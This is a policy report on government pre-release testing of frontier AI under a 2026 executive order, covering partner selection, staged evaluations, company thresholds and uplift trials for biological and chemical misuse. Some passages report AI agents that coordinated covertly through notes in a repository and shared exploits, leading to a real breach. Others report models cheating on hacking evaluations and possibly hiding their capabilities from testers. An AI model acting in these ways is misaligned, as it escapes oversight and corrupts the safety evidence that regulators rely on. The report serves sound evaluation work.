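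An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, though some in the industry had wanted only 14. President Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quotes Sacks calling the cut to 30 days a "game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

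Sacks's claim depends on which version of the model the government receives. A company usually has a working model some weeks before launch, and it could submit that early version without delaying the launch while its own staff finished the model. But officials reportedly encouraged companies in August to submit models as close to release as possible. If the model is already finished when the government receives it, a full 30-day review delays its release to trusted partners by a month, unless the company needed that time anyway for its own checks.

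Even a full month would be short for some tests. Automated tests can finish in days, but measuring uplift with human volunteers takes longer because testers have to recruit them, divide them into groups with and without the model, and grade their work. In 2024 the Energy Department had 30 days for a first evaluation of nuclear and radiological risks alone. The current order covers only hacking, which makes the deadline more realistic.

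The NSA director must first decide whether the model is covered, which normally requires a test, and this step may fall outside the 30 days. Developers can ask for the decision while a model is still under development, but the order sets no deadline for it. A company that asks early could have its answer before the review begins, but one that asks late may have to wait or release the model without an answer.

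### What the developer gets back

Developers mainly get a second opinion on their security. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had described concrete improvements they made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. The companies and the agencies all benefit from presenting the work as a success, but the companies' published accounts of particular changes are better evidence than general thanks would be. Under the order, a developer may also receive the results of the classified benchmark and help choose the trusted partners.

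Companies also gain political goodwill by giving the government access. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Companies had reason to want this, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote when the order came out that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

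### How trusted partners are chosen

Before the order, developers alone decided who got a powerful model early. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that used Mythos for cyber defence, and OpenAI ran a similar group called Daybreak. Under the order, the developer and the government select trusted partners together, to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

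It doesn't explain what happens if the two sides disagree. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a CNBC report that a new programme called Gold Eagle would require companies to get government approval before bringing any partner into a launch. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". By then, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 approved organisations, and OpenAI had shared the names of its GPT-5.6 preview partners with the government.

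No public criteria exist for becoming a trusted partner. Another part of the order may indicate who could qualify. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But that doesn't entitle any hospital or bank to early access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

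Critics from opposite political camps object to this. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that the government will not disclose the partners or the reasons for its decisions. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. The Center is a committed opponent of the president, but under the present rules outsiders would have no standard for judging such a choice.

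The Federation of American Scientists has proposed publishing the criteria for choosing partners while keeping the partners' names confidential. A rejected applicant, such as a water company, could then at least find out why it was turned down. There is a fair argument for keeping some of the names secret, because a list of partners would show thieves where to look for the model, but that argument doesn't apply to the criteria.

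### Where access fails

Some developers never enter the process. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, and companies that wanted to submit open-weight models were unsure whether they could. Chinese developers have little reason to seek the US government's goodwill, so agencies have to test their models after release. The secrecy may also reduce participation among American companies. Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the August briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

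A government can also ask a developer not to share a model with another country's testers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give the models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

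By October 11 the administration had reversed the restriction, according to a *Telegraph* report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even so, a single request from Washington had interrupted relationships that UK AISI had spent three years building with these companies.

Models that a company uses only internally are a more serious gap. The order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a model that nobody plans to release has no review date. Such a model can still do damage, and in one case a government review shortly before launch would have come too late. At a security conference in August 2026, OpenAI researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to events in early May. According to the account Nolan summarises, AI agents evaluating an unreleased model had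 trouble with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and handed tasks to each other.

CAISI can test a model at this stage if the developer offers it. The order also lets developers approach the government about models under development. In both cases the developer decides whether to involve the government, and it may not yet know that the model is dangerous.

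Finally, a developer can change a model after the test. It might train the model further, loosen a filter that annoys customers, or connect the model to new tools, and any of these could outdate the government's result. The request for nearly final versions reduces the problem before launch but doesn't cover later updates, and the order doesn't require a company to resubmit a model it has changed. CAISI's agreements allow testing after release, so the centre can check the version on sale, but the public is already using it by then.

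## How tests are staged and what triggers the next stage

In AI testing, "stage" can mean a point in a model's life (during training, before release or after release). It can also mean a step in a staged evaluation, a sequence of tests in which the result of one decides whether a more demanding one follows. Agencies test at several points in a model's life because different dangers appear at different times. They run the less demanding tests first because experts are scarce and many models don't need their attention.

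### During training, before release and after it

Outside testers have mostly worked in the weeks before release, through the same kind of external interface that customers use, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. This timing suits testing for misuse by the public, but it is too late to test for risks from the company's own earlier use of the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put this period of internal use at weeks or months. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

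On October 12, 2026, UK AISI took up the problem in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which warns that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, places the gaps in the cycles of training and evaluation. Testing is itself one of those practices, since agents under evaluation had caused real harm at both UK AISI and OpenAI earlier in the year. The institute sets out the controls it considers most urgent and wants to develop them with companies, perhaps as a basis for formal standards later, but it does not seek to make them compulsory. Five weeks later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed controls on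 training and internal deployment among the gaps in British regulation, along with pre-release safety evidence and a power to stop.

Developers have begun to add checks of their own during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still writing the framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, from August 2026, describes a review before staff start using a model internally.

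Outsiders could take part at this stage if they worked inside the company. GovAI proposes "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee. They would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well the model's aims match its developer's. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments. UK AISI's Control Red Team already does some related work by attacking the monitors that companies use to watch their own models, according to a July 2026 AISI research update.

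For the whole life of a model, the main American guidance is NIST's draft on managing misuse risk, known as AI 800-1. NIST issued a second version in January 2025. It is voluntary and addresses developers, and it has seven objectives, which follow roughly the order of a project:

1. anticipate how people might misuse the planned model;
2. plan how to manage that risk;
3. protect the model from theft;
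4. measure the risk of misuse;
5. make sure the risk is under control before release;
6. watch for misuse after release and respond to it;
7. be open about all of this.

The early steps matter most for staging. Before training a model, a developer is supposed to estimate what it will be able to do, for instance from the results of earlier models, and decide how much risk to accept. Later test results can then be compared with that estimate and risk limit. If the finished model is far more capable than forecast, the developer probably needs to change its plans for guarding and releasing it. The draft lets each developer set its own acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both follow it and still release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

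### From cheap tests to expensive ones

Automated question sets come first because they cost the least. A tester gives the model hundreds of questions and software scores the answers, often within hours. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to help anyone with a difficult laboratory procedure, so the testers can save their experts for another model. A high score is a reason to test further, but it doesn't show that the model could guide someone through the procedure.

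The next stage is long tasks, in which the model acts as an agent with tools and a goal that may take many steps to reach. The outcome depends heavily on how much computing the testers let it use. When UK AISI raised the usual limits in 2026, the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier all changed. A limit that is too low can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless and end the sequence too soon. The institute has released a tool, optstop, that directs computing to where it is most useful by continuing a test while the estimate is uncertain and stopping once it is precise enough.

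Expert red-teaming costs even more, because specialists must spend days or weeks testing one model. Trials with human volunteers, which measure uplift directly, are usually the slowest and most expensive step.

Governments have worked together most closely on automated testing, the cheapest stage. The international network of testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued guidance on automated tests in July (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance does not cover red-teaming or expert assessment, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, such as how reliably they perform and how to build the closed environment they work in.

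A score alone isn't always enough to decide which stage a model should go to next. UK AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a good result may mean the model took a shortcut. Someone has to read the record of what the model did before deciding to spend a month of experts' time on it. An agency with only a few weeks before launch also can't wait for every result before arranging the next test, so it will often do better to run several stages at once.

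### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in May 2024 to study what happens when people use AI applications. The programme has three levels. Model testing checks whether an application does what its developer claims. In red-teaming, testers try to make it break its rules. In field testing, evaluators observe ordinary people using it in roughly normal conditions.

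Each of these levels measures something different, so they aren't stages designed to save money, and good results at one don't make the others unnecessary. For example, a meal planner might give accurate recipes in model testing but recommend peanuts to an allergic user when a red-teamer words the request cleverly. Field testing might also show that people ignore its warnings.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the public red-teaming exercise in ARIA's pilot, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in a "capture the flag" contest, a format borrowed from hacking competitions in which players score by achieving set goals. The goals were to get harmful food advice from a meal planner,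 factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. None of this is dangerous, which is partly why the public could take part, but preventing spoilers is much like preventing a system from revealing secret information.

The organisers picked red-teamers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers for a second exercise on October 24–26 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Two teams attacked office software from four developers, including a system that made videos from text and one that answered questions about documents. They tried to cause failures in six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, was a useful guide for red-teamers.

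Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises give meaningful results and that other countries could copy them, but they publish no success rates. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that the CAMLIS teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Without the number of attempts, nobody can work out how often an attack succeeded or whether one system was safer than another. Participants found some of NIST's risk categories too loosely defined to use, and NIST never published the report on the exercise.

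A large public team is useful because its members think of things that a developer's staff would not. Kennedy and colleagues criticise in-house red teams for lacking diversity and for relying on the developer's own categories of harm. National security testers can't use the whole method, because they can't safely ask 457 members of the public to try making a nerve agent. They also have no safe equivalent of field testing, so for the worst risks they have to infer real-world outcomes from laboratory results.

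### What sets off a test

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large models, before anyone has tested them | Small specialised models; gains from better methods or from more computing at the time of use |
| Benchmark score | Abilities that a test measures directly | Abilities nobody tested; models that underperform or cheat |
| Classified threshold for covered frontier models | Advanced hacking ability | Every other risk; models whose developers don't volunteer them |

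Training compute is the only one of these triggers that works before a model exists. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models, which it identified partly by using scaling laws, the observed relation between training compute and capability. AISI acknowledged that this method was imperfect and could miss some systems. Narrow models are an obvious example, and *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* had already put highly capable ones within the institute's remit. The institute's later finding about computing budgets shows another limitation. Training compute is fixed when training ends, so it can't describe how dangerous an agent is if the agent improves when its user pays for more computing.

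To catch gradual change, Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (raw computing adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of further training. The second trigger is useful because a model can become much more capable through many small updates, none of which would look important enough to test.

Benchmark scores are closer to what testers care about, but they arrive later because somebody must first have a working model and decide to test it. Scores also depend on the testers' effort. If testers choose poor tools or stop too early, the model may score below the threshold that triggers further testing. Setting that threshold below the level of real danger allows for some of this error.

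Executive Order 14409 uses a benchmark trigger with a secret threshold. The secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. A company also can't tell from its own tests how close a new model is, so it has to ask. The order directs the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, so they can presumably move the threshold as models improve. It doesn't specify any further tests for a model that crosses the threshold.

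### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agency has 1,000 models to check, 100 dangerous and 900 safe. It starts with a cheap automated screen that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones. Flagged models go on to an expert test, which catches 80% of the remaining dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the remaining safe ones. The agency treats a model as dangerous only if both tests flag it.

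If the errors are independent, the agency can multiply the rates. The series catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of dangerous models and flags 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of safe ones.

| Method | Dangerous models flagged (of 100) | Safe models flagged (of 900) | Expert tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 90 | 270 | 0 |
| Expert test alone | 80 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Screen, then expert test | 72 | 54 | 360 |

Using both tests in turn removes most false alarms and saves 640 expert tests, but it misses 28 dangerous models, more than either test would miss alone. The screen misses ten of them and the expert test misses the other 18.

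Independence means that the experts are equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the screen has made the same one. Real tests are unlikely to meet this condition. The same team may run both with the same weak software tools, or a model may recognise both as tests and hide its ability. The scoring software and a hurried expert might also both overrate a harmless model because it writes confidently about chemistry.

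The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If the tests flag a given kind of model at rates *p* and *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their verdicts on models of that kind, then

P(both flag) = *pq* + *r*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)].

With *r* = 0.5, the series catches 78% of dangerous models and flags about 15% of safe ones. False alarms rise from 54 to about 137 because the experts now tend to repeat the screen's mistakes instead of correcting them. The catch rate also rises slightly because the two tests now miss many of the same models, so the expert test misses fewer of those that the screen caught.

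Shared errors do more harm when an agency uses one test as a backup for the other. Suppose it runs both on every model and acts if either flags a danger. If the errors are independent, both tests miss a dangerous model only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time, so the agency catches 98% of dangerous models. With the same correlation of 0.5, both tests miss 8%, four times as many, and the agency catches 92%. An agency that wants the second test to catch what the first misses should therefore use a different method, different tools and preferably different people.

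The calculation also shows why a screen should err toward sending models on to the experts. If it flags a safe model, the agency wastes one expert test. If it passes a dangerous model, the experts never see it, so improving their test cannot help. Suppose the agency lowers the bar so that the screen catches 98% of dangerous models and flags 50% of safe ones. With independent errors, the series then catches 78 dangerous models instead of 72, but it needs 548 expert tests instead of 360 and produces 90 false alarms instead of 54. Catching six more dangerous models may justify 188 more tests if each takes an afternoon, but may not if each requires a trial with volunteers. Even with a perfect screen, the series would catch only 80% of dangerous models, because the expert test misses the rest.

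An agency can check its screen by sending a random sample of the models that passed to the experts anyway. In the original example, a random tenth of the 640 models that passed would include one dangerous model on average. Governments test far too few frontier models to measure error rates this way, and they have no agreed set of dangerous models to try the screen on. The people who set the bar therefore have to rely on judgement, which is another reason to set it low.

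### The developers' own thresholds

Companies also stage their tests, under policies they wrote themselves. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies define capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or to automate AI research, and commit the company to testing whether its models are approaching those thresholds.

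The basic logic is "if-then". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how it should work. A company first states how much risk it will tolerate, then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection. If a model reaches the danger level, the protections must meet their standard. If they can't, the company stops developing or deploying the model until they do.

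The thresholds below are shortened. Each has a date because companies revise them often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| Company and version | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research | Other thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons; a separate threshold for novel weapons | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves | Harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings |
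| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High" level) | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Hacking: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates a research team's work | Hacking: help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm. Manipulation: systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

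OpenAI also has a "Critical" level for abilities that would open new routes to severe harm, such as AI research that needs no people.

These thresholds are qualitative, so testers have to judge how much help is "significant" and who counts as a novice. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers use different assessment methods depending on their resources, the ability they expect from a model and how they plan to deploy it. Two companies could therefore test the same model against similarly worded thresholds and reach opposite conclusions.

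Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps, including a pause. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests the standard was not impossibly high. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good practices but a vague policy would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

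### Whether a government result counts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide whether their own models have crossed a company threshold, so a government test result can't settle the question by itself. A company can treat an agency's findings as evidence, and it would find a strong result from CAISI or UK AISI awkward to ignore. But it may also reply that the agency measured something else. The NSA's threshold for a covered model and OpenAI's "High" level for hacking, for example, are separate standards, so a model could meet one and not the other.

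Whether a threshold has been met can depend heavily on how a company reads its own policy. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they mean that a company can meet its own threshold on the basis of a forecast, without any model having failed a test, which is a result that no government evaluation of a single model could have produced.

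The same company announced on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No American testing programme had the authority to order a step that strict, and the company could reverse it as freely as it had taken it.

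The law gives company thresholds some force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The European Union's code of practice also calls for such documents. If a developer declared a model below its threshold but CAISI found that the model gave novices a great deal of help with a known pathogen, the finding might help California argue that the company had violated its own framework. However, Stelling and colleagues warn that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer with a loosely worded framework would have plenty of room to argue that it had complied.

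## Testing for biological and chemical misuse

Agencies test models for biological and chemical misuse to find out whether a model would enable someone to make a weapon they couldn't have made without it. Nobody can test this directly, so testers use substitutes, ranging from question sets to laboratory trials in which volunteers spend weeks working with harmless materials. The results conflict. Models outscore experts on many of the simpler tests, but in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, those who had the models were no more likely to finish the work than those who didn't.

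### Why biology became a priority

A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so a small group could in principle harm people all over the world. Governments also have less control over the ingredients than they do for nuclear weapons, which need fissile material that states track and guard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) points out that biological threats start from natural, abundant materials and need only common laboratory equipment. Much of the remaining protection comes from how few people have the skill to do the work.

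Some of that skill is knowledge that people can write down, such as which steps to take and in what order. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice, such as how to tell at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy. A language model can supply a great deal of written knowledge but probably much less of the tacit kind. A model is therefore dangerous if most would-be attackers fail because they don't know what to do, but less so if they fail because they lack hands-on practice.

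Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, which limits how far one attack can reach, but they raise the same question about knowledge and skill as biological weapons. UK AISI has a single Chem-Bio team for both.

Government involvement matters more here than in most areas because few people can write and mark the tests. Experts on biological weapons work mostly in a few government laboratories and agencies, whereas security companies employ many skilled hackers. Governments are also spending heavily on defence against biological threats. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to them. It is backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

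### Questions written by experts

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

Models overtook the biology experts at the beginning of 2024. By 2025 the best model earned about 61% of the marks, 1.6 times the experts' score, and performance in chemistry was quickly catching up.

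WMDP is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. A model's high score on it doesn't show whether a person who lacks the technical vocabulary could get that knowledge out of the model. *SciHazard* (2026) criticises existing question sets, including WMDP, for testing recall of facts instead of realistic misuse. The SciHazard benchmark covers the whole course of a misuse attempt, in 12 disciplines.

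Marking is another weak point. Software can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but testers often use another language model to judge open-ended ones. *SciHazard* warns that such judges lack expertise and tend to respond to superficial features, so they may reward an answer that sounds right but would fail in practice. UK AISI uses a panel of model judges for its troubleshooting questions and is still working on how to check the judges.

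### DualChem, a test built with a company

CAISI and Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for AI, developed the chemistry benchmark DualChem under a research agreement they announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the benchmark appeared 20 months later.

The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. According to Scale's materials, earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. But DualChem's questions are realistic and ambiguous, because a chemist can often use the same process to make something useful or harmful.

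Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the DualChem benchmark. FedScoop reports that accuracy was generally near 50% and that the best models reached about 67%. These scores are hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. PhD-level chemists scored below 50% on UK AISI's chemistry questions. Those questions are different, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly, but a model that gets half the questions wrong on a hard test may still know as much as a specialist.

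The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use, which surprised the researchers. Scale expected models to refuse more often when they assessed a question as high-risk and low-benefit, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but it found no such relationship. The models' assessments of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'.

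Answering a flagged question isn't necessarily a failure. Most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question have a legitimate reason, and a model that refused all such questions would be useless to chemists. But developers can't rely on a model's own risk estimate as a safeguard if it has so little effect on whether the model answers.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, said the team also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem can't measure that by itself, because doing so requires a comparison group working without the model. Scale has a commercial reason to present the project as a success, since it hopes to build similar tests for other parts of government.

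### Planning and troubleshooting tasks

Longer tasks come closer to what a real user would want from a model. UK AISI asks models to write protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for experiments that have both legitimate and harmful uses. AI judges score each protocol out of ten. A protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component, so the experiment couldn't work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

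The institute then had selected protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check that those with high scores worked. Few testers do this, although without it a high score may only show that the model writes convincing protocols.

Troubleshooting tasks test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. This matters because experiments often fail and beginners can seldom tell why. UK AISI's experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, while the best models scored a little over 80%. By late 2025, every frontier model the institute tested beat the experts. On a separate set of virology questions, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts who answered questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

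Models have also improved at reading photographs. UK AISI wrote questions about photographs a struggling novice might take, such as one of a contaminated dish, and models overtook experts on these questions in mid-2025. This weakens the argument that a text-based assistant can't detect what is going wrong in the lab, at least when users send it photographs.

Models did worse at designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. They could find the right DNA sequences in online databases from general instructions, but they struggled to complete a design, for instance by joining the sequences in the wrong order. In 2025, a model could therefore answer questions about an experiment better than a specialist and still be unable to design a plasmid that the experiment depended on.

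Newer tests involve AI agents that use or build specialised software. Developers of biological AI tools, such as programs that design molecules, sometimes publish only part of their methods to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test called ReproBAIT, in which coding agents try to recreate such tools from limited public information. If the agents succeed, withholding the rest of the method gives much less protection than the developers hoped.

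### Expert red-teaming

A written task has an end point that its author set in advance, whereas an expert talking with a model can follow up on an unexpected answer, ask for another route when the first is blocked, and notice a small error that would ruin the experiment.

The main limitation of testing with experts is that it doesn't show how much the model would help a novice. Experts ask precise questions and discard bad advice, so their sessions show roughly the most that a skilled user could get from the model. It is also hard to know what an expert would have achieved without the model, and two experts may disagree about whether an answer saved a day or a month of work.

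Experts are the right people to test, though, when the danger is that AI makes skilled users more capable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" by letting expert users try out far more designs than before. A trial with novices would not detect this, even if the most dangerous users turned out to be competent scientists working faster.

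### How to measure uplift

Uplift compares two success rates. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the model and *p*₀ the rate without it, then

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀, or as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀.

A report should give both the ratio between the success rates and the difference between them, because either can mislead alone. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task. If a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio is ten and nine more people succeed. If it raises the rate from 50% to 55%, the ratio is only 1.1 but 50 more people succeed. The difference better predicts the number of extra successes, as long as the people in the trial resemble those who would try in real life.

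Researchers often publish a third figure, the odds ratio. The odds are the number of successes for each failure, or *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates, but when success is common it is much larger. UK AISI found that non-experts who used models to write protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. That could mean the success rate rose from 20% to 54%, or from 50% to 82%, both of which are much smaller than a 4.7-fold increase.

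Small effects on rare successes are hard to detect. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a model with no effect would produce a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

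| Success without the model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 | about 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4 | about 70 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 | about 80 |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1.1 | about 1,560 |

The first row is arguably the most important for public safety, because very few people could complete a dangerous project today and a model that doubled their number would matter. It also requires the largest trial in the table.

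CAISI has begun writing guidance on such studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on November 24, with comments open until February 22, 2027. The main published trials predate the draft, so their organisers had to define "novice" and "success" themselves.

### Trials at a computer

The less expensive kind of human trial takes place at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how novices performed with several frontier models and with only the internet. The study used eight sets of biology problems and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, each did the coding tasks under one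 condition.

With models, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers' headline figure of 4.16 is larger because it is an odds ratio. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favours the novices.

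More surprisingly, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. This may be because the participants asked the wrong questions or failed to recognise the right answers.

Desk trials give much better evidence of uplift than question sets because they have a control group. But participants only produce written answers and don't have to make anything work. Scale AI, whose researchers ran the study with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, chose a digital setting partly because a participant who gained dangerous knowledge would still have to turn it into action.

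### Trials in a laboratory

A laboratory trial tests hands as well as knowledge, but it can't use dangerous materials. The organisers need a stand-in, a harmless procedure that requires much the same skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, list five properties that a good one should have. In order of importance, it should be:

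1. safe, even if a beginner makes a likely mistake;
2. difficult enough that almost nobody can finish without the model;
3. similar to what a particular kind of attacker would have to do;
4. divided into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next;
5. measurable by instruments, without relying on an observer's opinion.

They tried this with ten laboratory employees who had never done such work. The task was to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five people could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished.

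These numbers are too small to show whether the model helped. If it made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. The task was also too easy, since most of the control group eventually finished, and experts advised anyone who got stuck.

The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could talk and take video from a camera, often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on this sort of detail rather than seek statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They are right that ten careful observations can reveal how a model helps or misleads. But a government deciding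 whether a model is dangerous also needs quantitative data on how often it helps.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had minimal laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

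Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, and were given goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used an AI model.

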